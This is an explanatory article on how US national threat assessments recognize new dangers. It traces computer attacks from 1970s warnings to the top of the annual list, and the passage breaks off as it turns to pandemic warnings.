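# How national threat assessments come to recognize new technological dangers

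## What is a national threat assessment, and when has it recognized a danger?

A national threat assessment is a government's regularly updated written judgment of the dangers facing the country. The best-known example is the United States' Annual Threat Assessment, an unclassified report that the Director of National Intelligence gives Congress each year on behalf of the intelligence community. That community consists of 18 agencies, including the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the intelligence side of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI). For many years the report was called the Worldwide Threat Assessment. After it is delivered, the agency heads usually answer questions about it on camera before congressional committees.

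The public series goes back to the mid-1990s and is a dated record that anyone can read, which is rare in intelligence work. It shows when the officials responsible for warning the US government first listed computer attacks or pandemics, and how much space they gave them. The record has to be read carefully because a danger can be "on the list" in several different senses, and because the public list is only part of what the agencies tell the government.

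### Who writes it

The National Intelligence Council, a body of senior analysts inside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), drafts the U.S. assessment. For ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), the council worked with every part of the intelligence community and with the wider government, using information available up to 14 March 2026. The work takes months, according to *What Happened at the Trump Administration's Annual Threat Assessment Hearing?* from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

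The agencies also prepare their chiefs for questions at the hearing. Lieutenant General Robert Ashley, who ran the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) from 2017 to 2020, described the routine in The Cipher Brief's *A Worldwide Threats Hearing Guide from the Bleachers*. Preparation starts six to eight weeks before the hearing. Analysts guess the likely questions, then take the director through two-hour round tables, first by region and then by subject (weapons, counterterrorism, disruptive technology). The director then goes through practice sessions with tough questioning and a final mock hearing, where the analysts grade his answers. Ashley studied from two books of about 200 pages each, one classified and one unclassified. The analysts took care to keep policy out of the answers.

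The president, however, chooses most of the people who submit and defend the document. Three of the five witnesses in 2025 were new political appointees, according to CSIS. In June 2026 President Trump used the director's post itself as leverage when he said the Senate hearing for his nominee, Jay Clayton, would not go ahead, which left Bill Pulte to take over as acting director, according to Nextgov's *Intelligence director hearing cancelled as Trump pushes for controversial voter bill* (2026).

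### A habit that broke twice

On 25 January 1994, R. James Woolsey, then Director of Central Intelligence (the official who coordinated the intelligence agencies before 2005), testified in open session about threats to the United States. James Clapper, who headed the Defense Intelligence Agency and returned two decades later as Director of National Intelligence, sat beside him. They covered the former Soviet Union, China, trouble spots from North Korea to Haiti, and the "transnational concerns" of weapons proliferation, terrorism and illegal drugs. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Committee Activities* (1995) lists the session, which took place when the committee was opening far more of its hearings to the public than before.

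The committee dates its annual series from that year. By February 1996 the familiar title appeared on the prepared speech by Deutch (1996), *Worldwide Threat Assessment Brief to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*. Nothing required the series to continue, however. At the 1997 hearing, transcribed in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *National Security Threats* (1997), Senator John Glenn remarked that this was the one hearing each year that was open "by tradition" rather than by committee rule.

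The tradition lapsed in 2015, under a new committee chairman, Richard Burr. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report of the Select Committee on Intelligence* (2017) records an open hearing on 12 February 2015 that dealt only with terrorism, with the head of the National Counterterrorism Center as the sole witness, and a closed session on threats in general on 24 February. At the next open hearing, a year later, Senator Martin Heinrich complained about the gap, and Burr conceded the point. The Federation of American Scientists reported the exchange. The lapse was limited to this one committee and did little damage, because the director still published an assessment in 2015 and the Senate Armed Services Committee still questioned intelligence leaders about threats in public.

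The lapse of 2020 was more serious. It began with the hearing of 29 January 2019, when Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, and Gina Haspel, the CIA director, gave answers on Iran and North Korea that appeared to contradict the president. The next day Trump called the intelligence chiefs "passive and naive" and suggested they go back to school. A year later ODNI officials quietly asked both intelligence committees not to hold the hearing in public, according to CNN's *Intelligence officials ask Congress not to hold threats hearings after angering Trump* (2020). They did not formally refuse, and the written report was still due to be published. Adam Schiff, who chaired the House committee, had invited Joseph Maguire, the acting director, to testify on 12 February. The week before, the committee confirmed that there would be no hearing, according to CBS News' *House intel briefing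 on worldwide threat assessment delayed*. The House committee had not held a public threats hearing since 2016.

The written report did not appear either. By early March a final draft existed, and two senior officials who had read it described its contents, including a warning about pandemics, to Walcott (2020), in *The Trump Administration Is Stalling an Intel Report*. The administration had postponed it without explanation and never released it. In the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report of the Select Committee on Intelligence United States Senate* (2021), senators of both parties put the missing hearing down to scheduling conflicts, "sustained assertions of witness unavailability" and an apparent general reluctance among administration officials to discuss threat assessments in public. (The same report names 1999 as the only earlier year without a threats hearing. The closed session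 of 2015 evidently counted.)

The Federation of American Scientists' *2020 Congressional Hearings* (2020) lists a hearing with a similar name, "Worldwide Threats to the Homeland", before the House Homeland Security Committee on 17 September 2020. That was a separate exercise by a different committee and could not replace the missing text. Anyone tracking when dangers enter the assessment therefore has less public questioning to study for 2015 and no assessment text for 2020.

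### What Section 617 requires

When Walcott wrote in March 2020, the director had no legal duty to present the assessment or to publish an unclassified version. Doing so had merely been the custom since 2006. Congress changed that on 27 December 2020 with Section 617 of the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2021, which now stands in the U.S. Code as section 3043b of title 50. It obliges the director to do the following:

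- submit an assessment of worldwide threats to national security by the first Monday in February each year, to the intelligence and armed services committees of both chambers;
- submit it in unclassified form, with a classified annex allowed only to protect intelligence sources and methods;
- testify about it in an open hearing if the committees ask, and move to a closed hearing immediately afterwards for anything that would expose sources and methods.

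In the Congressional Record's *Joint Explanatory Statement* (2020), the two intelligence committees wrote that a request from a single committee was enough to trigger the duty to testify. Without that clarification, an administration might have argued that "if the committees ask" meant all of them had to ask together. The statement came ten months after the hearing that never happened, and it looks very much like an attempt to fix what had gone wrong.

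The statute is a narrow fix. Nobody seems to treat its deadline as binding. ODNI released the 2021 edition on 13 April and dated both the 2025 and 2026 editions March. More important for new dangers, the statute does not list subjects to cover, define a threat or set a scoring method. The director can legally drop a danger without giving a reason, even if it filled two pages the year before.

The statute also doesn't specify how far ahead to look. ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2025) sets its own horizon, stating in its introduction that it focuses on the most direct and serious threats "primarily during the next year", and the 2026 edition does the same. In 1996, Deutch had set out to cover threats "now and into the next century". The shorter horizon suits missile programs and terrorist plots but not slow or unprecedented dangers. People who want those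 dangers included have to rely on a clause in the same introduction about threats where attention now may prevent something worse later.

### What stands behind the public text

The annual assessment is the public part of a much larger, mostly secret output. The President's Daily Brief is a short classified summary of the day's most important intelligence, written for the president and a few officials the president selects. Outsiders see an item from it only when someone declassifies or leaks it. A National Intelligence Estimate is slower and more formal. The National Intelligence Council drafts it on a single subject, the agencies argue over the wording until they reach a joint judgment, and an agency that still disagrees can include its dissent. Most estimates stay classified. Congress sometimes chooses the subject. In the act that contains Section 617, it also ordered estimates on Afghanistan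 and on the threat of global pandemic disease.

The law lets the director withhold only what would endanger sources and methods, so most of what the agencies believe should appear in the public version. In practice the public version is thin. Ashley said foreign adversaries watching the open session "are not going to hear anything that they don't already know", and described the closed session as more in-depth. The Australian journalist Daniel Flitton found the 2018 edition useful for transparency but otherwise bland, a box-ticking exercise with little genuine insight.

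If a sentence appears in a published assessment, the intelligence agencies were willing to stand behind it in public on that date. A missing sentence supports much weaker conclusions. The 2020 draft is the clearest example, because officials had read its judgments but the public record for that year is blank. Ashley also said of the 2018 and 2019 hearings, "I never felt any pressure not to unpack the threat as DIA assessed it". There is no reason to doubt that, and it is consistent with what happened in 2020, because political pressure can stop an assessment from being published without changing its wording.

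An administration's policy views can also affect an assessment's wording, or at least its framing. The foreword of the 2026 edition credits success in border enforcement to "President Trump sealing the U.S.–Mexico border", and draws on the president's National Security Strategy to explain why some threats to the country are less acute. The document thus mixes policy statements with analysis, and an outsider cannot always tell them apart.

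### Does the order mean anything?

The introduction to ODNI's *2021 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2021), which the blog mplgovinfo (2021) reprinted, includes a disclaimer that the order of topics does not necessarily show their relative importance or the size of the threats. The 2018 edition had a similar disclaimer, which Flitton noted but still treated the ranking as important.

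Nearly everyone reads a message into the order in which a national threat assessment lists dangers. Lawfare's *Additional Thoughts on the DNI's Annual Threat Assessment* (2015) compared that year's "rank ordering" with the previous year's and found the top six identical. In *New Today*, the librarian Gary Price (2016) listed the contents of the 33-page 2016 edition, which opens with cyber and technology, ahead of terrorism.

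A classified ranking of threats has existed at least some of the time. At the 1997 hearing, Senator Robert Kerrey complained that the country tended "to slip from threat to threat following the curve of journalistic interests". He exempted the administration, because a presidential directive had set classified threat priorities for the agencies, and he wished that something similar could guide the public debate. The ranking that agencies use may therefore differ from the published one, which is the only one outsiders see.

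The introduction to the 2026 edition has no disclaimer about the order of threats. The foreword states that threats to the homeland come first, with the rest arranged by type and region. This editorial principle shows what the director wanted Congress to see first, but it is weak evidence about which danger the analysts think is largest.

### How a risk register does it differently

The Cabinet Office has published Britain's National Risk Register since 2008 as the public version of a classified assessment. The register lists possible emergencies, including accidents and natural hazards as well as attacks, and scores each one for likelihood and impact.

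Officials begin by writing a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk, which is the worst version of the event they consider plausible after excluding highly unlikely extremes. For a flood, it would specify roughly how large an area goes under water and for how long. They then score that scenario rather than the hazard in general. In the 2023 edition, likelihood runs from 1 to 5: below 0.2 percent, 0.2 to 1 percent, 1 to 5 percent, 5 to 25 percent, and above 25 percent. These percentages are the chance of the scenario happening within five years for accidents and natural hazards, or within two years for deliberate attacks. For attacks, officials also weigh the attackers' intent and capability and the target's vulnerability. Impact runs from minor to catastrophic and combines several kinds of harm, including deaths, economic cost and the loss of essential services. A scenario with a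 2 percent chance of happening within five years and catastrophic consequences scores 3 for likelihood and 5 for impact, and officials plot it on a five-by-five grid with the other risks.

The grid's large advantage for recognizing new dangers is that it can include an unlikely risk if the impact would be catastrophic, without anyone having to name an enemy who intends it. The American assessment is written in prose and has no such grid, so a new danger has to compete for space, mostly with states and groups whose intentions are known.

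But the scores are less certain than they look. Both numbers depend on which scenario someone chooses. Experts can use decades of records to estimate the likelihood of a flood, but for something that has never happened, the percentage is a guess. Planners who prepare for the written scenario may then face a different one.

### Levels of recognition, and the lag

"The government recognized the danger" can mean at least five things. The table sets them out, with the officials who mostly control each one.

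| Level of recognition | What to look for | Who mostly decides |
|---|---|---|
| Passing mention | A clause or sentence in a passage about something else | The drafting analysts |
| Own section | A separate heading in the assessment | The National Intelligence Council and the director |
| Dedicated estimate | A National Intelligence Estimate on that danger alone | The council, or Congress by law |
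| Place at the top | First or nearly first in the text or the opening testimony | The director, with an eye on the president's priorities |
| Funded agency | An organization with a budget and the job of dealing with it | The president and Congress |

Dangers do not reach these levels in a fixed order, and decades can separate one level from another. Illegal drugs had a funded agency from 1973, when President Nixon created the Drug Enforcement Administration. At the first of the annual open hearings in 1994, two decades later, they came at the end of the list of transnational concerns. In 1997 George Tenet, then acting Director of Central Intelligence, put drug trafficking inside the third of five "critical challenges", behind Russia, China and the hostile states. By March 2026 "Foreign Illicit Drug Actors" was the first topic in the assessment.

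Drugs came first in the assessment even though deaths from them were falling. It attributed more than 38,000 US deaths in the year to September 2025 to fentanyl and other synthetic opioids, and reported that this was a fall of nearly 30 percent. That is still an enormous toll, and one can argue that drugs deserved first place all along, but a worsening trend can hardly have moved them there. The decision to put the homeland first, and the border first within that, explains it better. Even before drugs ranked first, the Drug Enforcement Administration's intelligence work was among the budgets that the Senate Intelligence Committee reviewed for 2018 to 2021.

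The recognition lag is the time between the first serious expert warning of a danger and a stated level of recognition. Its length depends on the level chosen. For drugs, counting from 1971, when Nixon called drug abuse "public enemy number one", the lag is two years to a funded agency and more than fifty years to the top of the annual assessment. Quoting only one of these figures would mislead, though both are correct.

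The starting date is the less reliable end of the measurement. Nixon's line was a politician's declaration, and experts had worried about narcotics for much longer. For most dangers, someone can find an earlier warning, often from a person few colleagues took seriously at the time, and choosing an earlier start makes any government look slower. The open hearings also began only in 1994, so the lag to a first mention in the series is meaningless for a danger as old as the drug trade. The measure works best for dangers whose first serious warnings came after the assessments became public, or not long before.

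## How did computer attacks move from a 1996 warning to the top of the list?

Computer attacks had their own heading in the public worldwide threat assessment by February 1996, but the warning behind it was already about 25 years old. In 1967 the Pentagon asked a task force under Willis Ware, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, to study the new practice of letting many people, some without security clearances, use one computer at once through remote terminals. The task force concluded in its February 1970 report, *Security Controls for Computer Systems*, that nobody yet knew how to protect secrets on a shared machine that outsiders could also reach. The Defense Department kept the report classified for five years.

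Ware's group had leaks and clever programmers in mind. On 17 September 1984, President Reagan signed NSDD-145, a directive on telecommunications and computer security that came closer to the modern worry. In it he warned that foreign nations were already exploiting electronic systems on a large scale, and that terrorists and criminals could do the same. This first presidential response put the National Security Agency in charge of protecting government systems, including civilian ones that held sensitive but unclassified information. Opponents could object without disputing the threat, because many in Congress simply did not want a military spy agency supervising civilian computers. In 1987 Congress passed the Computer Security Act, which gave the civilian part of the job to the National Bureau of Standards.

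In 1986 Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who managed computers at a laboratory in Berkeley, traced a 75-cent accounting error to West German hackers who were breaking into American military computers and selling what they found to the KGB. In *Computers at Risk* (1991), a National Research Council committee warned that a future terrorist might do more damage with a keyboard than with a bomb.

### Two paragraphs and an empty box

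In the written version of his February 1996 brief, Deutch gave the security of information systems its own heading and two paragraphs, between the sections on economic security and the environment. He called the threat "at present, difficult to measure". He wrote that intrusions into corporate and financial systems were growing, but that his agencies had identified only a handful of countries with formal programs for "information warfare", then the term for attacking an enemy's computers and communications.

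In the speech he actually gave, he cut his discussion of computer attacks to three sentences at the very end, according to the transcript in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Current and Projected National Security Threats to the United States* (1996). Arlen Specter, the chairman, had opened the hearing with a list of more than a dozen subjects, from the Indian and Pakistani nuclear programs to the use of journalists as spies, but the list did not include computers.

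Senate staff found in June that the threat was hard to measure because few people were studying it. For the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Security in Cyberspace* (1996), they asked each agency how many people it had working on an assessment. Every agency agreed that the threat was substantial but admitted that few people were assigned to it. One agency sent ten people to the briefing, then conceded that only one person worked on the subject full time. A senior intelligence official compared the collection effort to toddlers playing soccer, all chasing the ball at once. No agency could produce a national assessment at any level of classification.

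An amendment by Senator Jon Kyl had already required a threat estimate within 120 days, but the director asked for more time. A former White House science official explained that the agencies usually had such information ready, but "as of today" they had none.

The staff attributed the gap partly to the law. The CIA could not collect information inside the United States, and the FBI did not collect foreign intelligence. Hackers routinely routed their attacks through computers in several countries, so an attack from abroad could look domestic until late in the investigation. Until then, the agencies responsible for foreign threats had to stay out of the case.

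Even the Pentagon hardly knew what was happening on its own networks. Its testers broke into 18,200 of its systems. The people running those systems noticed 910 of the break-ins and reported 246 of them to a superior, so only one break-in in 74 reached somebody who might have counted it. Several administrators told the staff that break-ins went unreported because reporting one could reflect badly on their own performance.

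### The data that companies kept

Banks and telephone companies had most of the remaining evidence, and they had commercial reasons to hide it, since disclosing an attack could drive customers away. In 1994 hackers in St. Petersburg stole $400,000 from Citibank. When the story came out the following year, six competitors tried to win over the bank's twenty largest customers by promising to keep their money safer.

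Security professionals told the staff how firms kept incidents quiet. Some ran their investigations through the general counsel's office so that lawyer-client privilege covered the findings. Others buried a report among so many other documents that no regulator would find it. The fine for a bank that failed to report suspicious activity was $5,000, and several companies said privately that they would spend much more to keep an intrusion out of the news. Companies also feared losing control of the case to the FBI, which wanted a prosecution, and therefore a public trial, when they wanted the intruder gone.

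Nobody knew the size of the hidden problem. One security firm informally polled a few others and estimated that American companies had lost more than $400 million in a single year, a thousand times the one substantial loss that the FBI could document. But security firms sell protection, so they have an interest in a high estimate. A separate anonymous survey went to 4,971 security practitioners, and only 428 replied. Of those, 42 percent admitted some form of intrusion in the past year, and 83 percent said they would not tell the police about one. The low response rate makes these percentages uncertain, but it also suggests that the industry was reluctant to discuss intrusions.

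Deutch (1996) confirmed the main points of the finding when he appeared before the subcommittee on 25 June 1996. His confirmation matters because the finding came from the subcommittee's minority staff, who wanted the government to do more and might have exaggerated the agencies' inattention. He said that getting intrusion data from banks and telecommunications companies "has been difficult" because the firms feared losing their customers' confidence. He believed that foreign organized crime was behind some of the attacks on these companies, and he was asking them to help look for proof.

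Deutch also said that in the summer of 1995 the National Intelligence Council had written a classified report, at the Pentagon's request, on foreign plans to attack the telephone network and the computers that control power distribution and oil refineries. The report was the first of its kind. The council was preparing a National Intelligence Estimate, which Deutch wanted by 1 December, and he and the deputy secretary of defense were considering a new center at the NSA. His greatest concern was a coordinated attack on power, air traffic control, finance or deployed troops. As far as he could tell, thefts from banks were still ordinary crime rather than part of such an attack.

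Deutch told the senators that a threat consists of intent as well as capability. That rule is sensible for missiles, which satellites can count, but it was awkward to apply to computer attacks, because almost anyone could get the capability from the internet and their intent would stay hidden until they attacked.

### An exercise, three young hackers and a trail to Moscow

In June 1997 the Joint Chiefs of Staff ran an exercise called Eligible Receiver. A small NSA team, posing as hackers working for North Korea, had to break into real military networks without warning the people who ran them, using only tools that anyone could find online. Within days the team was inside systems at the Pacific Command and the Pentagon's national command center. The attacks on power grids and emergency telephone lines were only simulated, so the exercise showed less about civilian infrastructure than later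 retellings suggest. It did show that the military could not keep out a small team with free software, and that no single officer was responsible for responding.

A year later Tenet (1998), who had succeeded Deutch, called it "an information war wake-up call of the highest order". By then Deutch's plans had largely been carried out. The estimate had been written as a companion to the October 1997 report of a presidential commission on critical infrastructure. A joint center for information operations had opened in mid-1997 at Fort Meade, the NSA's home. In May 1998 President Clinton had signed a directive on protecting infrastructure.

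In February 1998, an incident known as Solar Sunrise showed that the danger was real. Someone broke into eleven military systems that handled logistics, administration and accounting. None of the systems was classified, but the armed forces needed them to move troops. The United States was then close to military action against Iraq over weapons inspections. The intruders came in through computers in the United Arab Emirates, and officials feared that a hostile state had started a cyber war.

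The culprits were two young hackers in California and a teenager in Israel who directed them. *Cyber Threats and the US Economy* (Serabian, 2000), a CIA statement to Congress, described their method. They took their tools from a university website, installed programs that collected passwords, and left themselves a back door. Then they downloaded a patch from another university and repaired the hole they had used, so nobody else could follow them in. Finding them took the FBI, the Justice Department, the Air Force, NASA, the NSA, the CIA and several emergency teams.

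Solar Sunrise was a false alarm about a foreign threat, but it still spurred the government to act because it showed that officials in the middle of a crisis could not distinguish an intrusion by teenagers from an attack by Iraq. Serabian credited it with pushing agencies to coordinate. The FBI had just set up the National Infrastructure Protection Center to connect government with industry, and in December 1998 the Pentagon created a joint task force to defend its computer networks. The task force was a small step toward settling who was in charge, a question raised by Eligible Receiver.

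Moonlight Maze, the third case, was the only one with a serious adversary. In 1998 investigators discovered that intruders had been copying large numbers of unclassified files from the Pentagon, NASA, the Energy Department and universities, probably since 1996. They traced the intrusions to Russia, whose government never admitted anything. The intruders had not damaged or shut down any systems, and the owners had noticed nothing for about two years. Undetected copying required a different response, so the Pentagon began to route its traffic through a smaller number of monitored gateways, and in 1999 it placed the new task force under a permanent military command.

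The annual assessments barely moved in these years. In Tenet's *Current and Projected National Security Threats* (1998), delivered that January, information warfare had its own heading, last among the transnational issues, though Tenet placed that whole group at the top of his list. In Tenet's statement of February 1999, *Current and Projected National Security Threats*, it had to share a heading with the Year 2000 problem, the fear that old software would misread the new date, and the date problem got more words. In 2000 he put it after proliferation, terrorism, narcotics and organized crime. His language had become much stronger, however. An adversary who could interrupt the flow of information might "render us helpless", he told the committee, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Current and Projected National Security Threats to the United States* (2000). He did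 not mention Moonlight Maze in 1999 or 2000, although the press had reported it by the second hearing. (The senators had another computer problem on their minds that day. Both opening speakers complained about the way Deutch, author of the 1996 warning, had handled classified information.)

A few days after the 2000 hearing, a flood of junk traffic, later traced to a fifteen-year-old in Montreal, knocked Yahoo, Amazon, eBay and other large websites offline. Serabian told Congress that the attackers had taken the threat "out of the realm of the abstract".

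### After September 11

Terrorism topped the list even before the attacks of September 2001. In February of that year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tenet Puts Bin Laden First Among a World of Threats*, Tenet called Osama bin Laden's network the most immediate and serious threat to the country and described its ability to attack computers as "rudimentary". A year later, Tenet (2002) centered his assessment, *Converging Dangers in a Post 9/11 World*, on September 11 and the links between terrorists, other enemies and weapons of mass destruction.

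The intrusions continued. From about 2003, hackers whom investigators traced to China copied files from defense contractors and military laboratories in a campaign that officials called Titan Rain. But the new Department of Homeland Security had absorbed the FBI center created in 1998, and the department's cybersecurity chiefs resigned one after another. Deutch in 1996 and Tenet in 1998 had each given computer attacks a heading in the assessment, but the subject had been so forgotten by the time it returned in 2008 that the Military.com article *intel community recognizes cyber threat* (2008) reported that year's mention as the first in any public version.

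Mike McConnell, who had run the NSA from 1992 to 1996, brought the issue back after becoming Director of National Intelligence in early 2007. That May he told President Bush that a successful computer attack on a single large bank could do more economic damage than the September 11 hijackers had done. Bush asked for a plan, and in January 2008 he signed a classified directive that started the Comprehensive National Cybersecurity Initiative, a multibillion-dollar program to defend federal networks.

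The following month, McConnell's *Annual Threat Assessment of the Director of National Intelligence* (2008) gave "The Cyber Threat" a heading and a little over a page, after terrorism and weapons proliferation. McConnell named Russia and China as able to disrupt parts of the American information infrastructure, which neither Deutch nor Tenet had done in the sections they gave to the subject. He wrote that it was "no longer sufficient" to discover an intrusion, clean up and try to deter the next one. He listed foreign governments, nonstate groups and criminals as attackers, the same three kinds Reagan had listed in 1984.

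### A flash drive and a new command

In October 2008 NSA analysts found a hostile program sending signals from inside the military's classified networks, which have no connection to the public internet. It had arrived on a flash drive that someone plugged into a laptop at a base in the Middle East, and then copied itself across the network of Central Command, which was running the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Officials suspected Russian intelligence. The operation to remove it, called Buckshot Yankee, took more than a year. The Pentagon banned flash drives, and William Lynn, the deputy secretary of defense, later called the episode the most significant breach of American military computers ever.

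Officials no longer assumed that physical separation kept secrets safe. One organization had been responsible for defending military networks and another for attacking foreign ones, and the first had relied on the other's expertise to find the intruder. In June 2009 Defense Secretary Robert Gates ordered the two combined under a single Cyber Command. It began work at Fort Meade in May 2010 under General Keith Alexander, who remained director of the NSA.

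Break-ins to the government's own networks explain much of this history. Officials had data on those attacks, or could get it without asking a bank's lawyers, and no one could tell them that the victim was exaggerating. But break-ins don't explain every advance. Bush signed his directive nine months before the flash drive turned up, and McConnell's heading also came before it. The expensive program and the return of computer attacks to the assessment owe more to one official with an NSA background and access to the president. Even for Cyber Command, the main account that credits a break-in comes from Lynn, who was explaining the new organization to the public and needed a good reason for it.

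### First place came in 2010

News reports usually say that cyber threats overtook terrorism in 2013. On 12 March of that year, James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, presented an assessment that listed cyber first, followed by terrorism and organized crime, then weapons proliferation, according to Benton's *Cyber Tops Intel Community's 2013 Global Threat Assessment* (2013). Reuters' *Spy agencies say cyber attacks leading threat against US* reported that cyber had "supplanted terrorism". East Idaho News' *Intel Heads Now Fear Cyber Attack More Than Terror* said this was the first time since September 11 that anything other than extremism had led the assessment.

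In February 2009 Dennis Blair, then director of national intelligence, opened his testimony with the global economic crisis. ODNI (2009) listed four "emerging areas of concern" from his opening statement: the economy, climate change, energy and, last, cyber security. FCW's *Intelligence community assesses cyber threat* (2009) reported his judgment that malicious activity had become more sophisticated and more serious over the year. McConnell had written nearly the same words in 2008.

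On 2 February 2010, the *Annual Threat Assessment of the US Intelligence Community* (Blair, 2010) opened with "Far-Reaching Impact of the Cyber Threat" and gave it about three pages. The economy came second, and terrorism did not appear until page 7. Blair had good reason to begin with terrorism, because a man had tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit on Christmas Day, less than six weeks earlier. At the hearing, the intelligence chiefs agreed that another attempted attack in the coming months was certain. Reporters led with that, which may be why few people remembered the order of the written text three years later.

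Blair's public evidence came from the private sector. He cited the Conficker worm, which had taken over a huge number of computers, and "the recent intrusions reported by Google", which had announced three weeks earlier that hackers in China had broken into its systems. He called the intrusions a "wake-up call", the phrase Tenet had used for Eligible Receiver twelve years before. He did not mention the flash drive in his pages on cyber, and Lynn disclosed it only that August. Google had volunteered the kind of information that Deutch could not get in 1996, which gave Blair something he could discuss in public while the worst military breach was still secret.

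Clapper went back to opening with terrorism in 2011 and 2012. At the 2012 hearing, the FBI director, Robert Mueller, predicted that cyber would one day become the leading threat, and from 2013 Clapper put it first. Garamone (2013), in *Clapper Places Cyber at Top of Transnational Threat List*, a Defense Department news story, wrote that people would have laughed at the idea a decade earlier. Rosenzweig (2014), in *World Wide Threat Assessment 2014*, noted that cyber came first again in 2014, ahead of terrorism. It stayed first through 2019. In 2021 the assessment began with China, and cyber moved back among the transnational issues.

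The cyber threat that Clapper ranked first in 2013 was mostly the steady theft and smaller-scale damage already under way, and the agencies did not expect a catastrophe. Security Magazine's *Cyberattacks, Terrorism Top U.S. Security Threat Report* quotes his assessment that there was only a "remote chance" of a major attack on critical infrastructure within two years, one that would cause something like a long regional power failure. No such attack occurred in that time.

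### Counting the years

The table measures the lag to each level from two starting points, Ware's 1970 report and *Computers at Risk* in 1991.

| Level of recognition | Reached | Years from 1970 | Years from 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own heading in the assessment | February 1996 | 26 | 5 |
| Dedicated estimate | By June 1998 | 28 at most | 7 at most |
| First organizations to coordinate a response (FBI center, Pentagon task force) | 1998 | 28 | 7 |
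| First place, for one year | February 2010 | 40 | 19 |
| Military command | May 2010 | 40 | 19 |
| First place, lasting | March 2013 | 43 | 22 |

The first mention came no later than 1996, but a witness may have raised the subject in 1994 or 1995. The table leaves out the small center that the NSA had run since 1981 to rate the security of computer products, because nobody there dealt with attacks.

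The delay is more fairly measured from the 1991 warning than from Ware's, which came 43 years before computer attacks topped the list. When Ware wrote, very few computers were connected to each other, and an enemy could not have turned off a city's lights through one. His group understood the weakness long before attackers had much to gain from it. The 1991 warning described roughly the danger that the assessments later listed. The government took only five years to include that danger, but about twenty to put it first. It was also slow to build an organization of any size to deal with it. Most of the delay fell in the years when terrorism absorbed the government's attention.

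### What first place did not stop

In June 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps the records of federal employees, announced that hackers had stolen the files of about 4 million people. A month later it said they had also taken background investigation records on 21.5 million people. Applicants for security clearances had disclosed their debts, drug use, mental health treatment and foreign friends in those records, which were now probably in Beijing. Clapper called China the leading suspect. In February he had put cyber first in the assessment for the third year in a row, but the hackers had already copied the background files by then.

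The office's own inspector general had complained about weak security for years, and in November 2014 had suggested shutting down systems that lacked a valid security authorization. But listing computer attacks first in the assessment did not require a personnel agency to replace its old computers, and Cyber Command defended military networks, not the office's. The office had never considered itself a target, though its records were valuable to a foreign spy service.

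The next two failures were on private networks. In May 2023 Microsoft and several governments disclosed that Chinese state hackers, whom Microsoft named Volt Typhoon, had entered critical infrastructure in Guam and elsewhere in the United States. The hackers used the machines' own administrative tools, which made them very hard to distinguish from staff. In February 2024 American agencies judged that the hackers were preparing to disrupt communications, energy, transport and water systems in a crisis or war, and that they had been inside some networks for at least five years. The intelligence community had correctly warned Congress in January 2019 that China could disrupt a gas pipeline for days or weeks, and some of the intruders were already in place at about that time.

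The classified report of 1995 had been about attacks on the telephone network. In the autumn of 2024, an espionage campaign against American telecommunications companies, known as Salt Typhoon, became public. Chinese hackers had broken into at least nine of the companies, where they collected call records, listened in on some senior political figures, and reached the systems the companies use to carry out court-ordered wiretaps.

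Companies still owned most of the networks and held most of the evidence of attacks. Congress did not pass a general law requiring critical infrastructure companies to report serious attacks until March 2022, almost 26 years after its own staff had described why companies kept quiet about them. The law left the details to a rule that the government had not finished when Salt Typhoon came to light.

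The assessment of March 2025 named both campaigns. The one of March 2026 names neither.

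## Why did years of pandemic warnings leave governments unprepared for COVID-19?

US intelligence agencies completed a joint estimate on a pandemic in June 1987, about ten years before their first on computer attacks. For the next three decades they warned that disease could kill enormous numbers of people, and Congress received a similar warning in each of the three years before COVID-19. The American government did little in response to these general warnings. Its agencies then took most of January 2020 to focus on the actual outbreak, and people still argue about which failure did more harm. British officials, by contrast, had planned for a pandemic but expected the wrong virus.

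### A forecast about AIDS that came true

Doctors first identified AIDS in 1981. Six years later, the Director of Central Intelligence's *Sub-Saharan Africa* (1987), a secret estimate that the CIA released in 2017, reported that the disease was spreading out of control south of the Sahara. Its analysts admitted that most of their reports were anecdotal or came from small medical studies, but they still estimated that 2 to 5 million Africans were infected and that the number could reach several tens of millions within ten years. Some of their best evidence came from hospitals. Doctors in Kampala had seen no AIDS patients in 1981, but by early 1986 were seeing one or two a day.

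Much of the estimate is about the Cold War. The analysts expected AIDS to kill the managers and soldiers who would be hardest for African governments to replace, and they feared that new leaders would blame the West. They attached an annex on disinformation because Soviet propaganda was blaming the disease on the United States. They also noted that Cuba and the Soviet Union had thousands of people in Africa who could catch it. Intelligence analysts thus first treated disease as a cause of political trouble abroad, and they still largely did so thirty years later.

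The agencies returned to the subject in August 1990 with the Director of Central Intelligence's *Sub-Saharan Africa's Worsening AIDS Crisis* (1990). A year later, the Director of Central Intelligence's *The Global AIDS Disaster* (1991), which an assistant secretary of state had requested, forecast that 45 million people worldwide would have caught the virus by 2000. The forecast was almost exactly right, though the virus spread slightly faster than predicted. According to figures in a later estimate, about 47 million people had caught it by 1998, of whom 33.4 million were living with the virus and 13.9 million had died of AIDS.

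But AIDS was an unusually easy pandemic to forecast, because people carry HIV for years before they fall ill. Nearly everyone who would develop AIDS by 1996 was already infected in 1991, so analysts could work from a rough count of infected people. They don't get years of warning when cases of a respiratory virus double every few days.

### The estimate of January 2000

The National Intelligence Council widened the subject to all infectious disease in *The Global Infectious Disease Threat and Its Implications for the United States*, an estimate published in unclassified form and drafted mainly by Noah and Fidas (2000). Noah came from the military's medical intelligence center, which later became the National Center for Medical Intelligence and played a leading part in 2020. Noah and Fidas reported that infectious diseases caused between a quarter and a third of the world's deaths, and that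 the annual US death rate from them had nearly doubled since 1980.

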